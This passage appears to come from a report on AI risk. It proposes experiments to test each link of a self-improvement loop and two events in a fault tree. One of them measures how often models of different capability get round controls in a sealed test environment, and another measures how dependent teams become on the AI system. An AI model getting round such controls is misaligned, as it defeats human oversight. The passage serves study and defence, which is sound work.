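| Capability to revenue | Give random groups of customers different models and compare what they spend | Spending also depends on what rivals offer |
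| Revenue to compute | See whether unexpected changes in revenue lead to changes in later orders for compute | Investors may make up for lost revenue |
| Compute to capability | Train models that differ only in compute | The largest training runs cost too much to repeat |
| Capability to research | Give random groups of researchers older and newer models | Faster work may not lead to more discoveries |

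Testing the research link is feasible. Suppose two models are four points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, researchers using the newer model should work about 1.4 times as fast as those using the older one. At the 15% needed for self-sustaining growth, they should work about 1.7 times as fast. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing these two speedups, a company would need about 340 tasks done with each model, assuming that one task in six takes more than 2.7 times as long as a typical one.

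Researchers can also run a small closed-loop version of the research link, as SelfSearch did. The experiment would need many more tasks than SelfSearch used and several independent runs, and the agents should improve the training of a small model as well as their own tools. The result might not apply to research where success is hard to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% improved by pursuing targets that a machine could check, such as passing a test of their code.

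The loop also feeds two events in the small fault tree, and a company can test both links. For event A, it can place models of different capability behind the same controls in a sealed test environment and record how often each gets round them. For event C, it can withdraw the AI system from randomly chosen teams for a week and see which work stops. It can repeat this every six months to find out whether people become more dependent on the system as they use it more. A permanent withdrawal is harder to cope with than a week without the system, so a team that can't manage the week would almost certainly be unable to cope with losing the system permanently.
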